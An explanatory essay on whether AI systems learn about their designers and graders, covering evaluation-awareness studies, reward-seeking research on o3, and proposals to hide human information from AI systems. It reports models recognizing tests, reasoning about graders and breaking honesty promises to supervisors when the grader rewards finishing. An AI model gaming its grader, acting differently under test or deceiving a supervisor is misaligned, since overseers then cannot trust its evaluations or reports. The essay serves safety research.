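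The 98% is less impressive than it looks. If each symbol is one statement and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, counting how many of the first five statements come from each set would also give the right answer 98% of the time. The edited state is better evidence, because it shows that the network's output depends on what it has recorded. Even so, an author here is just a list of statements, so the network only needs a variable with three values and has nothing to learn about why anyone writes.

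Andreas also discusses experiments on real text. In one, Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and fixing its value controlled the tone of the reviews that the network generated. The unit could represent either the reviewer's intention to praise or complain, or how favourable the text is so far, since the two nearly always coincide in a review.

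The closest Andreas comes to a test of aims is an experiment by Lin and colleagues with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common falsehoods. Before each question, they put a text that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, together with unrelated questions and answers. The share of truthful answers rose from about 38% to 58%. After a text full of conspiracy theories, it fell below 20%. The added texts contained none of the answers, so the language model must have carried something over from one subject to another. That could be a writer's aim of telling the truth or a learned association between a scholarly tone and correct statements, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. Andreas claims only that language models sometimes form partial representations of authors' beliefs, desires and intentions.

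The argument from the loss implies that inferring the aims of the engineers who selected the training text would do much less to reduce a language model's loss, except where the text describes those aims.

A second test of the argument uses agents that learn to cooperate. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained three agents to cover three landmarks, one each, without colliding. With the same partners throughout training, the agents settled into fixed habits. In one run, the third agent took the third landmark in 99% of successful episodes. The researchers then paired this agent with two scripted partners that each went straight to a fixed landmark. The group succeeded in 78% of episodes when the partners left the third landmark free, 5% when they left the first, and 2% when they left the second.

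In another version, the researchers shuffled the order of the agents in every episode, so that no agent could rely on fixed assumptions about its partners. These agents did about equally well with scripted and familiar partners. A linear probe on their first hidden layer predicted which landmark a partner would end up at with 50% to 70% accuracy, against 33% for guessing. A probe on the raw observations was less accurate, which suggests that the agents had computed something about their partners rather than just copying their input.

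This matches the argument, since agents with fixed partners learned habits, while agents with shuffled partners recorded what each partner was about to do. But the comparison is incomplete. With fixed partners, a probe could score well by always naming a partner's favourite landmark, so its accuracy doesn't show how much else those agents recorded. Matiisen and colleagues also didn't edit the hidden states to check whether the agents used the information. A partner's next destination is a very simple intention, and it changes between episodes, whereas a designer's purpose usually stays the same.

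### The shortest description of a varied task set

The argument about a fixed designer is based only on the loss. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and a designer may be the simplest explanation of a varied set of tasks.

Suppose one programmer writes a thousand programs that generate tasks about coins, urns, number rules and much else, and tunes each program so that its tasks are neither trivial nor impossible for her network. If each program's settings take 10 bits to describe, a full list takes 10,000 bits. But if her aim determines most of the settings, a description of the aim and a method for deriving settings from it could be much shorter than the list, just as AlphaGo's goal is shorter to describe than its weights. A network with limited storage might come to represent something like this aim, even though every task comes from the same programmer.

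The method for deriving settings takes the most bits to describe. Orseau and colleagues note that if computing time doesn't count, redescribing an agent as a device adds at most the length of an *interpreter*, a program that turns goals into actions. For a human designer, the interpreter has to include what she knows, how she reasons and which shortcuts she takes. A network trained only on her tasks would have to learn all this from them, and describing it might well take more than 10,000 bits. A language model has already learned a lot about people from text, so the additional description could be short. The counterargument is therefore much stronger for language models than for the networks trained on coins.

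Computing time also matters. Working out what a person with a given aim would do can require searching through many options, and Andreas points out that a network with a fixed number of layers can't in general carry out such a search. Looking up a stored frequency takes very little computation, so a network could keep the stored frequencies because they are faster to use, even though they make a longer description.

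The shortest description also doesn't have to include a person. "An ordinary learner needs about ten examples" describes the tasks, and it might compress the thousand programs as well as the programmer's aim does. It would also predict her next program equally well, as long as her circumstances stay the same. The two descriptions make different predictions only if her circumstances change, for example if she replaces her network with one that learns twice as fast. Someone who knew her aim would then expect harder tasks, while someone who knew only the rule about ten examples would expect tasks of the same difficulty.

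## Large models that reason about test writers and graders

A language model trained on exam papers, marking guides and articles about AI benchmarks has learned a lot about the people who set tests. Its answers sometimes depend on this knowledge, and the reasoning it writes before answering sometimes mentions those people or the programs that score it. It is often hard to tell whether the model inferred something from the tasks or had already learned it from text.

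### Answers without the question

Someone who sees only the four options of a multiple-choice question should pick the right one about 25% of the time. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open language models the options without the question, after a few worked examples in the same format. They used three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (common sense). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did better than a baseline that always picks the most frequent letter. The largest margin was on HellaSwag, where Llama 2 scored 58.5%, 33 points above the baseline. The test resembles the one for hypothesis-only classifiers, except that these models saw at most 25 examples from each benchmark.

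The researchers tested three explanations. The first was that the models had memorized the answers. To check this, they showed the models each question but removed whatever distinguished the options, for example by printing the correct answer four times. The models did hardly better than the baseline, so they had not memorized which letter was correct. They may still have recognized the wording of some correct answers.

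The second explanation was that each option contains clues to whether it is correct, even without the others. When the models judged each option separately as true or false, they did worse on ARC and MMLU than when they saw the options together, so they must also have compared the options. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better with separate options. People wrote the correct answers in HellaSwag and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have been enough to tell them apart.

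The third was that the models reconstruct the question. The researchers had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as showing the options alone. They read 50 cases in which Llama 2 had picked the right answer on ARC this way. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the invented question, and 18 of those questions meant the same as the original. In 50 cases where Llama 2 had picked a wrong answer, none of the invented questions meant the same as the original. Llama 2 could therefore sometimes recover the question, but most of its successes had some other cause.

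In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) repeated the test with 12 newer models. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC without the questions. Writing out their reasoning first improved the models' options-only accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The researchers also sorted 180 pieces of written reasoning by strategy, and found that some relied on a superficial cue. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "car engine" over "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle" because the other three belong in a kitchen. The answer was correct, but the reason was unrelated to the question, which asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

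More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or guessed the question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original in 83% of cases where the model then answered correctly, and in 9% of cases where it answered incorrectly.

These figures depend on the assumption that the written reasoning is related to how the models chose. The researchers found some support for this, since GPT-5 could predict a model's answer from its reasoning more than 90% of the time, and the models mentioned cues in their reasoning that the researchers had planted in the options. The researchers still treat the reasoning as soft evidence, because a model could choose an option in some other way and then write a plausible justification.

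### Test-wise people

People also use such strategies. In *An Analysis of Test-Wiseness*, Millman, Bishop and Ebel (1965) defined *test-wiseness* as the capacity to use the features of a test or the test-taking situation to get a high score, and considered it independent of knowledge of the subject. Some of its elements, such as using time well, help with any test, but two depend on who wrote it. One is using cues, such as a writer's habit of making the correct option longer than the rest. The other is considering the writer's intent, for example by answering at the level of detail the test seems to call for.

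Suppose the options are 12 cm, 12 m, 12 mm and 15 cm. A test-wise student might choose 12 cm because each of the others differs from it in only one respect. She could have reasoned that the writer wanted plausible wrong answers, and that changing one part of the right answer is an easy way to produce them. Or she could have noticed over many tests that the option most like the others is often correct. She chooses 12 cm either way, but if she then learned that this writer wanted to catch test-wise students, she would expect a trap only if she was reasoning from the writer's aim.

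The options-only experiments don't include a change of this kind. Guessing the question comes closest to considering the writer's intent, but it doesn't require representing the writer's aims. A model trained on many exams can estimate which questions usually come with options like these, just as a coin network estimates which coin usually produces a given string.

### A remembered colour code

ARC-AGI is a puzzle benchmark unrelated to the ARC science questions. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. People see the ten possible cell values as colours, while language models receive the grids as lists of digits.

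*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a report on the 2025 competition, quotes reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta. These are the colours that ARC-AGI uses for those digits, but the prompt mentioned neither colours nor ARC-AGI. Nothing about the digit 3 suggests green, so the model can't have derived the colours from the puzzle. Even if it had known the ten colours and assigned them to the digits at random, it would have had only a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right.

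Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model's training data contained enough ARC material for it to recognize the benchmark from the format alone. They can't tell whether the model's developers intended this, or how much it helps the model solve puzzles. The example shows that a model can learn a designer's choice by recognizing the kind of task and recalling what it has read, without inferring the choice from the tasks. Here it recalled only a colour code, but a model could in the same way recall anything people have published about a benchmark, including who made it and why.

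### Telling tests from real use

*Evaluation awareness* is the ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers often measure it by showing a model transcripts of both kinds and asking how likely each is to be a test. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random test transcript above a random one from ordinary use (0.5 for guessing). *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), the nine models in that study scored up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on transcripts in which a model acts as an agent. It also reports scores above 0.75 in a newer comparison of 12 models and 13 benchmarks.

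As with the classifiers that could tell collections of photographs apart, a high score doesn't show which cues the model used to identify the source. Test questions often have lettered options and fixed templates, while users write more loosely. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) therefore varies format and purpose separately, with some test material written as conversation and some real requests in benchmark format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) uses a similar design in a wider study of open models. The cues may depend on model size, since *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) argues that larger models rely less on format and more on context. It also lists memory of well-known benchmarks as a separate source of awareness.

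The task itself can also make a model suspect a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, uses records of the institute's staff working with Claude Code to distinguish suspicion due to the task from suspicion due to the environment. It notes that suspicion due to the task may be unavoidable. Some risks arise only in high-stakes work that nobody yet gives to AI systems, so a model that knows how people use it has good reason to suspect a test.

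*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the internal activations of six open models with their written responses. A linear probe separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. But at least 93.9% of the models' responses to questions from an honesty test contained no sign that they had noticed a test. The prompts that the probe scored as most test-like were hardly more likely than others to elicit remarks about being tested, so these remarks are a poor guide to which prompts a model internally treats as tests. Adding the probe's direction to the activations did make the remarks more common, which shows that they are connected to the internal signal.

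Heidari and colleagues could also examine earlier stages of training for two of the models. The internal distinction between test and real prompts was already present after training on text alone, and became clearer after developers trained the models to follow instructions. The probe may partly reflect format, though, because its real prompts came from chat logs and its test prompts came from benchmarks.

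Developers now report on evaluation awareness when they release a model. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behaviour. Heidari and colleagues note that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on another frontier model's alignment because that model so often mentioned being in a test.

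### Reasoning about graders

Developers train many current models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program called a *grader* scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, followed an experimental version of OpenAI's o3 through part of this training and published the results in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). Schoen and Nitishinskaya analyse the same training run further in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog.

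During the run, the share of alignment tests that the model identified as alignment tests in its written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training tasks included no such tests. The share of technical ability tests that it mistook for alignment tests stayed at zero, so the rise did not come from a general tendency to suspect alignment tests. On both kinds of test, the model reasoned more and more about how something outside the scenario might score or monitor it, such as hidden tests that might run on its code.

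The researchers compared two prompts with almost the same format. One told the model that it was in an evaluation and that a score above a certain threshold would block its release. In the other, a score below the threshold would block it. Over the run, reasoning about the evaluation increased only when a high score would block release. The model was therefore responding to the consequences of the test, and not only to signs that it was a test.

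The model's vocabulary came partly from text it had read and partly from training. Across five alignment tests, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", and used the word for almost anything related to AI safety or testing. It presumably knew the name from reading about Redwood Research, a real AI safety organization. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly recognized a test but wrongly credited it to Redwood. Words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" were rare early in the training run and later came to refer to whatever was scoring the model.

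In a sample of real use, Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed reasoning about test writers or graders in only about one in 10,000 of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and three in 10,000 ChatGPT responses. Such reasoning can matter more in unusual settings. In August 2026, METR reported that agents involved in a security incident seemed to be acting mainly to find out how their scorer worked.

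A decline in such reasoning is hard to interpret. In a test about falsifying records, it appeared in 54.9% of samples near the end of the run and in 2.7% of samples from the o3 that OpenAI released. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning this way or had only stopped writing it down. Activations can reveal reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that, during the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading.

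### Beliefs from text, habits from training

Højmark and colleagues come closest to distinguishing what a model learns by reading about graders from what it learns by training under them. They fine-tuned two copies of the same version of o3 on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor.

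| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The difference within each row comes from the documents, since the two copies were otherwise identical. That difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two versions, which suggests that reinforcement learning made the model more responsive to what it believed about its grader.

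A second experiment makes it less likely that the later version had just absorbed the documents better. Its documents set different authorities against each other over harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law as training went on. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, their effect changed much less during training. Training therefore mostly increased the influence of the grader, whose score determines what training reinforces, rather than that of the developers who chose the grader for a purpose.

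The method also gave the right answer when the researchers checked it on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular authority. They acknowledge that the two sets of documents may differ in ways they did not notice, and the results apply only to the tasks they tested.

If a model acts differently when its grader's preferences change, its behaviour depends on a belief about what the grader wants, not just on a fixed habit. But Højmark and colleagues described the grader's preferences to the models in writing. Their experiment shows that models use such beliefs, and that training under a grader can increase this use, but it doesn't show that models can learn a grader's preferences from the tasks alone.

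Testing that would require a grader that no text describes. A researcher could choose a coding style by tossing a coin, reward it in thousands of tasks without mentioning it, and then ask the model what its grader prefers. The model might well answer correctly, since models fine-tuned on risky lottery choices were able to describe themselves as risk-seeking. But a correct answer would show only that the model knew the grader's habit, which need not have a purpose. To test whether the model can infer a purpose, the researcher could reward short lines and short names because she wants code that is readable on a phone. The model would then have to predict, without further training, that she would also dislike wide tables.

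## Whether tasks can be chosen to reveal nothing about their designer

A system that had never learned about people could not reason about what its graders want. Some safety researchers therefore propose training capable systems only on technical problems. Under one such proposal, *STEM AI*, developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it isn't reasoning about anything else.

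### The case against human models

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) sets out the reasons for caution about human models, meaning models of people's preferences, thinking or behaviour. In its main example, an AI system is built to design the public transport of a new city. Its developers first test it on invented cities, and the designs look good. If the system has a detailed model of transport and no model of people, the designs' looking good is fairly strong evidence that they are good. If it also models what people approve of, it may have fitted the designs to their approval.

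If half of the system's designs are good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, an approved design has a 90% chance of being good. If the system has learned what inspectors overlook, so that 60% of its bad designs pass, that chance falls to 60%. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such a system to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the material.

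They also worry about programming errors. A mistake that reverses a system's goal is probably less harmful when the goal concerns puzzles than when it concerns human welfare. A system that models people accurately is also close to being able to manipulate them.

When inspectors reject a strange design, developers change the system and try again. Over many rounds, this favours systems whose flaws the inspectors miss, even if no system is trained with human models or receives data about people. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the pressure on a system that uses a human model while it works. Choosing one of 1,024 candidate systems conveys at most 10 bits about the inspectors' judgement, while a million approve-or-reject ratings during training could convey up to a million bits.

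One objection to this approach is that it rules out useful human feedback on how a system reasons, since such feedback inevitably reveals something about how people reason. Without it, the system might reach correct answers by methods that nobody understands or would approve of. The system's ignorance of people may also be temporary, because a very capable system seeking more resources would have a reason to find out about the people who control them, and might learn quickly.

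Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that tasks chosen to reveal nothing about their designer are also hard to make useful. Someone has to turn what people want into a precise technical task, and such specifications usually leave out things people care about. They also point out that even puzzles contain information about their designer, especially if the designer adapted the puzzles to a human problem.

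### The same tasks from any designer

The researcher known as Davidad states a strict criterion in *Side-channels*, a post on LessWrong. Developers should train a system only on inputs that would be just as likely if "octopus minds made of organosilicon" had built it, in a universe where atoms follow the Bohr model, an early and inaccurate theory of the atom. Put formally, for every designer under consideration,

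P(tasks | designer) = P(tasks)

If every possible designer would choose the tasks with the same probabilities, then by Bayes' rule, seeing the tasks doesn't change a learner's probabilities for the possible designers. The mutual information between the tasks and the designer is zero, so no learner can get any information about the designer from them, however much computing power it has.

A task reveals nothing about which of two designers chose it only if both were equally likely to choose it. This is hard to achieve even with coin flips. A person might choose coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, while a being that counts in eights might choose 1/8 and 7/8, and the resulting strings would have different statistics. A program that allows any bias seems more neutral, but it would still reveal something about its designer if one of the two were more likely to choose it.

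Even if two designers are almost equally likely to set any given task, a learner can tell them apart after enough tasks, because small differences add up. If each task provides on average a thousandth of a bit of evidence against a rival designer, a million independent tasks provide a thousand bits, which would make the learner practically certain which of the two had set them.

Davidad's best example of suitable training is a system that learns Go by playing against itself. But people chose the game and its usual 19 by 19 board, and octopus minds would hardly be as likely to choose them, so Go fails a literal reading of the criterion. Self-play does still limit what the system can learn about the designer, because further games reveal nothing about the designer beyond what the rules and training code already contain.

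The same limit applies to any program that generates tasks, provided its random numbers don't depend on the designer. If the program is K bits long, its tasks can carry at most about K bits of information about whoever wrote it. For a two-kilobyte program, that is about 16,000 bits, whether it generates a thousand tasks or a billion. Problems written by people have no such small limit, because each new problem can reveal more about the people who wrote them.

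The criterion also covers more than the designer. Davidad suggests a simulator of Newtonian physics with randomly shaped objects as a more useful but riskier source of training data. Such a simulator would reveal roughly how large objects move in our universe, even if every designer here would have written the same one. A weaker criterion would hold the laws of physics fixed and vary only the designer:

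P(tasks | designer, physics) = P(tasks | physics)

This would let a system learn physics but prevent it from learning which beings set the problems. Davidad's version is stricter because he also wants to keep facts about chemistry and viruses from the system.

### Leaks from the computer

A system might also learn about its surroundings from the computer it runs on. Davidad therefore adds a second condition, that the computation have no access to clocks, networks or other unpredictable inputs. If a computer correctly evaluates a fixed mathematical function, the result can depend only on the function's inputs.

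Memory errors could break this rule, but they are rare. Davidad cites rates of 0.2 to 20 faults per billion device-hours and estimates that training GPT-3 took one to three million device-hours. That gives at most about 0.06 expected faults for the run, and a random fault would carry almost no information about life on Earth.

Commenters pointed out that the way computers do arithmetic can also leak information about the designer, though more subtly. Rounding errors can show whether numbers have 32 or 64 bits, and even how a computer divides a long sum among its processors. One reply was that binary numbers are a natural choice for any civilization, so their use reveals little about ours. That may be true of binary, but engineers made many less obvious choices, and each one narrows the range of possible designers.

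### How much engineering would pass

*I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, a 2022 LessWrong post, builds on Davidad's argument and claims that developers could keep a system ignorant of dangerous subjects without any loss of performance. A commenter disagreed, giving the example of designing faster processors. The system would need to know how chip factories work, what tools are available and how compilers translate programs. It would probably also need an English description of what counts as a working processor. The commenter thought that "a few extremely narrow slices at best" would be the same under different laws of physics.

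The post's author accepted that this might be a big concern but still wanted experiments on how much a restricted system can do. Another commenter pointed out that the format and range of the problems alone would probably reveal something about human technology and psychology. Both objections concern how many useful tasks satisfy the formal argument's premise, and neither affects the argument itself.

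Three possible task sets differ widely in what they disclose:

| Task set | What people choose | What the tasks could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of random programs | Instructions, alphabet, limits on time and memory | Which patterns the chosen machine makes common; limits that are round numbers in base ten |
| Theorems from a library written by people | Definitions, notation, which theorems are worth proving | Which mathematics interests people; the steps they consider obvious; names and other words |
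| Layouts of real chips | Circuits, spacing rules, limits on heat and power | Properties of materials; the state of manufacturing; what people use the chips for |

Tasks generated by random programs come closest to revealing nothing about their designer. A learner could still estimate round-number limits, such as Grau-Moya and colleagues' 1,000 steps, from where long outputs break off. If it already had information about people, it might guess that the designers count in tens. Drawing the limits at random would hide these numbers, but someone would still have to choose the distribution. The tasks could then reveal very little about their designer, but a system trained on them would learn little about any problem that people need to solve.

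Theorem proving has fixed rules for proofs but not for choosing which theorems to prove. Even if a developer replaced every name in a human-written library of theorems with a number, the library would still show which structures mathematicians find worth studying. Competition problems reveal more, since many concern the decimal digits of a number, which have no special importance in mathematics, and some include the year of the competition.

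The developer could instead generate theorems by applying rules of inference at random to a list of axioms. This would remove most of the human selection, leaving only the choice of axioms and sampling rule. Most of the resulting theorems would be dull, though, and if people picked out the interesting ones, the data would again reflect their taste. Even with a perfect theorem prover, people would still have to decide what to do with it. Kumar and Garrabrant use theorem proving as an example of a well-specified task whose solution doesn't obviously lead to a good future.

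Chip layout means placing the parts of a circuit so that the wires are short and signals arrive on time. Real circuits serve human purposes. For example, a display circuit handles three colour channels because human eyes have three types of colour receptor. A power limit of a few watts suits a device that runs on a battery and mustn't get too hot to hold. Spacing rules depend on the factory's equipment and the behaviour of its materials, so real layouts would fail Davidad's criterion even if they contained no trace of their users.

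A chip-layout task might reveal almost nothing about its designer if a program generated random networks of points and the system had only to arrange them on a grid with the shortest possible connections. But real circuits contain repeated blocks and regular memory arrays, and a system that had learned to expect these would do better on real chips. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a task set has to favour some patterns to be useful, and many of the useful patterns here come from what people build.

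### Hiding people from a system that answers their questions

Paul Christiano (2021) considers a more limited use of secrecy in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. He worries that a system trained to answer questions might learn to predict what a person would say instead of answering honestly. If the system had too little information about people to predict their answers, honest answers might be easier to learn.

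Christiano doubts that tasks can be chosen to reveal nothing about their designer, partly because the objects people make show how they think. A system that studies these objects can learn which concepts people find natural, and could then use that knowledge to predict their answers. He thinks a moderate leak of this information might be harmless, but it would make him uncomfortable.

He also argues that the question-and-answer training alone provides enough information to infer how people picture the world. Suppose a system controls a greenhouse and has its own detailed record of the temperature. Its trainers often ask whether the greenhouse is too hot, and answer "yes" whenever their thermometer shows more than 30 °C. The system can learn this threshold from their answers. If the thermometer sometimes sticks and the trainers then give wrong answers, the system can also learn that they rely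 on the thermometer. It could then predict their answers, including the mistakes, without any other information about people.

More generally, Christiano worries that the plan depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from a learner that keeps improving. Security engineers call this *security through obscurity* and avoid relying on it because one successful guess can defeat it. Christiano is more hopeful about using additional AI systems to make the training process too complex to predict, since their complexity could grow as the learner's does. He compares this to protecting a message with a secret key instead of hiding how the encryption works.

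He concedes that hiding information about people defeats the specific arguments he gave in two earlier posts for why honest answers are hard to obtain. He might return to this approach if others failed.

### Measuring what a system recovers

A comment under Christiano's post explains why such leaks are hard to measure. A researcher could train a second network, an adversary, to extract the hidden facts from the first network's internal states. But the adversary must not already contain those facts, or its success wouldn't show that the first network holds them. If the adversary is trained on examples of people, it may answer from those examples instead. If it is trained on very few, the first network might still hold the information in a form that the adversary can't read. Ideally, the researcher would repeat the training in many worlds with different kinds of people, which is impossible.

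Filtering a subject out of training text raises the same problem. Deleting explicit statements may not be enough, since Treutlein and colleagues' models could identify a city that no training example named. But those models had thousands of consistent clues, and the text left after filtering out a real subject may contain far fewer. A model could also answer correctly about the deleted subject because the filter missed a passage, or because the wording of a multiple-choice test gave the answer away.

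A researcher can separate these explanations by inventing facts and varying them. Suppose she makes up an island and tosses a coin to decide whether its people drive on the left or the right. She writes thousands of documents set there that never state the rule but mention things that depend on it, such as which side of a bus has the doors, and trains a model on them. If she repeats this 20 times with a new toss each time, a model that learned nothing about the rule would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting it right every time. She could also vary the number of indirect clues to measure how many a model needs.

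### Information without a reason to use it

Even when tasks contain information about their designer, training may not lead a system to extract it. Learning that some blocks come in threes would help a network trained on chip layouts to place them, but knowing that the blocks serve human eyes would not improve its layouts further.

Training offers little reward for modeling a designer who never changes, so a developer could try to keep a system ignorant of its designer by generating all the tasks with a single program. This might work even if the tasks failed Davidad's criterion. But the protection would be weaker than that of tasks containing no information about the designer, from which no system could infer anything about it, because a system might still make such inferences without being rewarded for them.

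Training during later use could reward the chip system for modeling the people who set its tasks. Suppose engineers send it their own circuits, rate its layouts, and use the ratings to train it further. Some engineers care most about heat and others about cost, and their circuits partly reveal which. The system would get better ratings if it inferred what each engineer wants, and it could draw on regularities in human-made circuits that it had learned before anyone rated its work.
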